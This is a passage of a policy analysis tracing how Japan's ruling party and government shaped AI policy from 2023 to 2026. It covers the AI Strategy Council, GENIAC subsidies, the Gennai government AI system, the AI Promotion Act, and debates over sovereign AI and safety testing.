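Taira's team gave the paper to Kishida on 9 May 2023. Two days later the government's new AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議, 2023) met for the first time, for forty minutes. Kishida attended, as did Takaichi, then minister for science and technology policy. Matsuo chaired the council, and its members included Kitano and Atsushi Okada, a lawyer from the party's working group. These three of the council's eight members had already advised the LDP.

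Kishida told officials to speed up their work so that the results could go into the June economic policy statement, according to Jiji Press's *AI戦略会議が初会合 岸田首相「可能性とリスクに対応」* (2023). Party proposals usually followed this timetable, and the white paper had arrived in good time.

The council published its provisional list of issues, *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), on 26 May. Like the party, it wanted Japan to take a lead in making international rules, but it took a different view on the white paper's first request. In the summary, the members explained that they were keeping the existing basic strategy and principles and adding to them in response to generative AI. They also compared generative AI with the invention of the internal combustion engine, as Kitano had done at the party's hearing in March. The similarity may reflect the small circle of experts whom both the party and the government consulted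 more than it reflects the party's influence.

Japan's year as chair of the G7 was at least as strong a reason for the government to act. G7 digital ministers discussed generative AI at Takasaki in late April, and the OECD was already working on the subject. At the Hiroshima summit of 19–21 May, the leaders told their ministers to start the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI, by the end of the year. On 30 October the process produced the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), in which the leaders welcomed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The party team had urged the government to use the G7 in this way, but Japan would have chaired the summit anyway and could hardly have avoided discussing AI that spring.

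The government followed the party's other recommendations to varying degrees. In its June 2023 intellectual property plan, it promised to work through questions about AI and creators' rights. On compute, Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes show that one participant at the council's second meeting argued that Japan needed its own basic ability to develop AI, because knowledge of the technology could decide how well the country competed in other fields. By February 2024, METI's GENIAC programme was paying for developers' compute. The AI Promotion Act did not come until 2025.

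In *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), the AI team called its own 2023 white paper the beginning of everything and "the Big Bang of Japan's AI". According to the 2024 paper's outline, the government had carried out most of the 2023 proposals or was doing so. That standard is easy to meet, since many of the proposals were only for ministries to continue an investment or consider a guideline.

The team's draft contradicts the larger claim. It describes four years of government AI strategies and the principles for "human-centred" AI that the government had adopted in 2019, and the council built on both. The delivery of the paper cannot have prompted the council either, because two days is too short a time to appoint eight experts and arrange for them to meet the prime minister and several other ministers.

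The party has a stronger case for having sped up the government's response than for having caused it. The draft had been public for six weeks when the council met, and the ministries had known about the hearings since February. In March officials had no plans for a new AI strategy, but by May they had a council attended by the prime minister. ChatGPT and the approaching summit would probably have forced some response anyway, but Taira's team had already questioned the experts and written a list of things to do, which must have made a quick response easier.

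## What did Amari and the party want on Japanese AI models and regulation?

Amari has said little on record about AI itself. His only known remark naming an AI system comes from a speech at a forum in Taipei on 28 March 2025. TVBS News reported that he warned of threats from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable language models had attracted worldwide attention that January. He thought Japan and Taiwan had to cooperate to create a safer AI ecosystem. TVBS paraphrased him and didn't give his reasons. The other guests included a former head of Japan's army, so Amari probably had national security in mind, perhaps Chinese access to data. Nothing in the account suggests that he feared losing control of AI systems or proposed rules for them.

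Amari's earlier warnings were about surveillance. In Tanaka's 2021 interview, he said that the principle of watching people is the same for a billion as for ten, and that some state might try to do it across borders. He wanted new international rules to protect freedom, privacy and business information. In September 2024, he told The Japan Times that biometric systems could recognise every face in a country within seconds, and that an electronically controlled society had an "exceptionally high affinity" with dictatorship. Face recognition is a use of AI, but Amari discussed it as part of digital technology in general. The standards he wanted democracies to set were for semiconductors.

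In March 2026 Amari divided the world into countries that can make the most advanced chips and countries that depend on others for them, according to the Taipei Times. He is not on record as applying the same division to language models. No issue of his newsletter, 甘利明の国会リポート ("Akira Amari's Diet Report"), on generative AI or Japanese models has come to light, and the party's documents do not establish his own opinion.

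### Should Japan build its own models?

In 2023 the party recommended that companies start with foreign models while the state invested in the ability to build Japanese ones. Supporters of domestic models usually make an argument about language first. Some researchers in Japan fear that relying on foreign models, which are trained on so little Japanese, will gradually make Japanese culture less distinctive. Shoji Watanabe of the Cabinet Office, in slides from September 2025 that included his personal views, argued that every region needs AI that has learned its language, customs and history.

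This argument has weakened since 2023 because the leading foreign models now write fluent Japanese. A Japanese developer may still do better on local history or a particular town hall's rules, but that is a much smaller advantage.

A better argument for Japanese models is about data. Hospitals, factories and ministries hold information that they may not want to send to a foreign company, and a developer who can train on it could build a model that outsiders cannot easily copy. Dependence on foreign suppliers is another concern, because they can raise prices or withdraw a service, by choice or on their government's orders. A Japanese model protects users against these risks only if they can run it without foreign help.

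The case against competing directly with American companies is mostly about money. The Cabinet Office's summary of the AI bill put private investment in AI in 2023 at about $67.2 billion in the United States and $0.7 billion in Japan, which ranked twelfth. Watanabe said Japan was struggling to compete on scale in general-purpose models. He attributed the country's lag to causes including too little investment, a shortage of skilled people and training data, and Japanese caution. He saw more hope in small models that perform well and in specialised ones built on good data.

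Watanabe also thought companies that use AI accumulate data, which can help them become developers later. If he is right, Japan's low rate of AI use is a problem for its developers too. The bill's summary cited surveys in which 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, against 46% in the United States and 56% in China. Among companies, 47% in Japan used it at work, compared with 85% in the United States.

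By February 2026 the government had a more optimistic view. *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), a Cabinet Office and METI briefing for the joint working group on AI and chips, argued that the competition was moving from scale to "integration". Developers had competed to train ever larger models on text from the web, but officials thought success would now depend on combining AI with data and know-how from factories, hospitals, care homes and building sites. They expected the most from physical AI, which senses and acts in the real world through machines such as robots, and vertical AI, which specialises in one industry.

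The theory is convenient for Japan, which has many factories and few giant AI companies. It is plausible for robots, because much of the data needed to train them is not on the web. But an American company with a better general model could sign a contract with the same factory and use the same data. Japanese developers will keep the advantage only if the owners of the data prefer to work with them, or if a small model works as well for less money.

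The Cabinet Office's policy overview of July 2026 still put vertical and physical AI first, mainly because Japan is short of workers. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population has fallen by about 15 million, or a fifth, in thirty years. The overview cited an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working hours, equivalent to about 12 million workers. The labour shortage is a good reason to use AI widely but a weaker reason to build the models in Japan, since an understaffed care home would benefit just as much from a foreign model.

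### GENIAC and the government's own AI

State support for Japanese models comes mainly through METI's GENIAC programme. In the first six-month round, METI paid small companies and start-ups a fixed sum and large companies half their costs. It emphasised that developers should publish what they had learned, so that the subsidy would also help companies outside the programme.

The second round started in October 2024, and METI scheduled the third for August 2025 to February 2026. By then METI wanted models that customers could use, and it favoured those that handle images or sound as well as text, cost less to run or specialise in a particular field. Smaller companies now had to pay a third of the costs themselves, but they could also claim the cost of preparing data. These changes fit Watanabe's advice fairly well. Six months of subsidised computing is enough to train a useful model and give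 engineers experience, but it is not a serious attempt to overtake OpenAI.

The first round also showed how hard it is to become independent. METI subsidised computing on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, so Japanese developers were learning to build domestic models in American companies' data centres. METI later opened the subsidy to any provider, and by November 2025 it was presenting GENIAC, domestic computing facilities and work on robotics as parts of the same effort.

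The government has also become a customer, as the party urged in 2023. The Digital Agency runs a generative AI system for officials called Gennai (源内). In May 2026 the agency began a trial with about 180,000 government employees. They would eventually be able to turn their knowledge of office procedures into "skills" for AI agents. The agency also planned to release part of Gennai as open source for local governments and companies.

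For Gennai, the agency decided to select and use large language models developed in Japan, to secure the country's autonomy in AI. The party had used the same Japanese word for autonomy, 自律性, for the first aim of its economic security strategy in 2020. The agency had also announced in October 2025 that it would work with OpenAI on Gennai, so autonomy here does not mean excluding foreign models. But the trial gives Japanese developers a large number of users doing ordinary work, which a computing subsidy cannot provide. If officials can choose between models, their choices will test the domestic ones harder than any benchmark a developer selects.

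### From "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty"

The AI project team's successor, a subcommittee on AI and web3, completed a new LDP white paper on 19 May 2026. *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) called for three changes in thinking, the first from "sovereign AI" (ソブリンAI) to "AI sovereignty" (AI主権).

"Sovereign AI" usually means systems that a country builds and runs itself, ideally on its own computers. Sovereignty over AI is a looser idea, which a country could have while using foreign models if it can decide on what terms to use them, protect its data and replace a supplier that fails or leaves. Gennai would be a modest step towards this if ministries can move their work between Japanese and foreign models.

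The party had never expected Japan to match the largest American developers soon, and the new wording fits that view. The summary slides, dated April, describe applying AI throughout society as the main area of competition and set a new national goal of becoming an "AI-driven state". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had told the subcommittee that the enormous changes facing human society had only just begun. The subcommittee wanted to redesign industry, public services and security on the assumption that they would include AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

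The drawback is that AI sovereignty is hard to measure, because a government can claim to control its use of AI with almost any mix of foreign and domestic systems. It is easier to check whether Japan has trained a competitive model. A practical test of sovereignty would be whether hospitals and ministries could keep working if an American supplier cut them off at short notice.

An interview published on the same day as the white paper shows why the party could not rely on domestic models alone. Taira, who by then also led the party's cybersecurity headquarters, discussed Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. His headquarters had made an emergency proposal for stronger defences because attackers might use the model too. According to Jiji Press' *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026), Taira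 insisted that the government's response had to include the large American technology companies. A power company could not use a Japanese model with weaker cyber skills to learn which holes Mythos could find in its network, so Japan needed the cooperation of foreign companies.

### How the party's request became a law

Earlier in 2023 the party had asked the government only to study regulation, including possible laws. In December the AI project team made a more specific emergency proposal on safety. It wanted Japan to have an institute to test advanced models, like those Britain and the United States had just announced. Kishida announced the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) later that month, and it opened in February 2024. It has no power to license models or order a company to withdraw one.

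Also in February 2024, members of the team's working group published an outline for a law on "responsible AI". This was the closest the party's AI group came to strict regulation. The government would have designated the developers of the most powerful foundation models and required them to test for serious dangers, protect their models from theft and report on their compliance. Companies that broke the rules could have faced financial penalties.

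The party kept a milder version of this idea in its spring 2024 white paper. The party wanted to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. Soft law would remain the basis of policy, and the government would add the minimum necessary hard law for the gravest risks. The amount of hard law would depend on what the government considered necessary.

The government's experts settled on very little regulation. According to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), the science and technology minister, Minoru Kiuchi, told the AI Strategy Council on 2 June 2025 that the government had based its bill on the council's interim report from February. The Diet had passed the bill as the AI Promotion Act on 28 May, with some opposition votes. Matsuo still chaired the council, and Okada, the lawyer who had helped with the party's first white paper, was still a member.

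In the 2026 white paper, the party credits its own proposals for the Act. It can reasonably claim that it argued early for legislation, and Taira was digital minister in the cabinet that introduced the bill. But the law has no designated developers, compulsory tests or fines, which were the most demanding parts of the 2024 outline.

### What the Act requires

The government gave two reasons for the Act: Japan's slow adoption of AI and public anxiety about it. In a KPMG survey that officials cited in their summary of the bill, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use, compared with 30% of Americans and 74% of Chinese respondents. Among the four countries in the summary, Japan had the highest share of respondents who agreed that AI needs regulation, at 77%.

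Most of the work under the Act falls to the state. The government's outline describes an AI Strategy Headquarters led by the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member. It can ask other public bodies for help. The government must draw up a basic plan for AI, and the Act directs it to:

- support research, and build facilities that developers can share
- train people and improve education about AI
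- take part in making international rules, and issue guidelines that follow them
- collect information, investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and consider countermeasures
- give companies guidance, advice and information

Companies that develop AI services or use AI in their business must cooperate with the government's measures. They are also supposed to try to use AI actively, which is unusual for a law about risk. Local governments, research institutions and citizens have responsibilities too. The draft that the Cabinet Office explained to the government's legal bureau in January 2025 has a separate article for the public.

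Suppose a company's image generator produces sexual pictures of real people. The government can investigate, advise the company to change the system and publish what it has learned. If the company refuses, the Act does not allow officials to fine it or shut down the service. They have to look for an offence under older laws, such as the criminal code or industry-specific rules. A company that wants government contracts or good relations with its ministry may well follow the advice anyway, but a foreign developer with no such interests in Japan has less reason to.

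The government adopted its first basic plan under the Act in December 2025. A Digital Agency briefing in January 2026 set out the plan and the new guidelines, and listed AI guidance from individual ministries. The Act also provides for a review, after which the government is to take any further measures needed.

### A request for alignment research

The upper house attached a non-binding resolution to the bill. In the first item, it asked the government to promote research from the viewpoint of AI alignment, which it described as making AI act in accordance with human ethics, values and purposes. The item set no budget and did not assign the work to any institution.

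Alignment is still a notable addition, since the party's 2023 proposals did not mention losing control of AI. But in the next item the upper house asked ministries to fully consider both the benefits of AI and how to reduce its risks, so it was hardly calling for a change of direction.

### Do light rules leave the worst risks uncovered?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the Japanese approach sympathetically in *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*. According to the paper, the Act is meant to promote AI, not restrict it. The government makes a plan, carries it out, checks the results and adjusts. This helps when the technology changes within months, because a detailed statute might end up regulating the models of two years ago. It also spares small developers the cost of complying with rules written for the largest companies. These are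 strong arguments for a country where half of all companies were not yet using generative AI at work.

Guidelines work best for ordinary harms, which officials can observe and correct. If a chatbot gives customers bad advice about pensions, a ministry can improve its guidelines in response. Guidelines are much less suitable for a model that helps someone attack a power grid, because the first serious failure might do enormous damage. Officials need to know before release what such a model can do, but the Act does not require developers to tell them.

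The party recognised part of this problem in an emergency proposal of 19 December 2025. It wanted developers around the world to ask AISI to test their most advanced models before announcing them. AISI would at first rely on other public and private organisations for the technical work and later do it itself. The party took Britain's institute as its benchmark. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity testing, cooperation agreements with the leading developers and an early AI summit in Japan.

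The party asked for better testers, but not for a legal duty on companies to submit to tests. A developer can therefore skip AISI, whether it considers its model harmless or suspects the results would delay its launch. Good relations and technical skill may persuade most of the major companies to take part, but they will not help much with a company that refuses, and that is the case where a legal power would matter most.

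A Japanese law could not solve all of this either. The most capable models come from abroad, and a developer might respond to strict rules by releasing its model everywhere except Japan. Japanese companies would then lose access, while attackers elsewhere could still use the model against them. This is perhaps the best argument for the party's caution, and it also explains why Taira has come to consider international rules so important. In a Tokyo speech, which Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026) reported in June, he warned that openness to AI could not by itself keep innovation and safety in balance, and he wanted global rules that included China.
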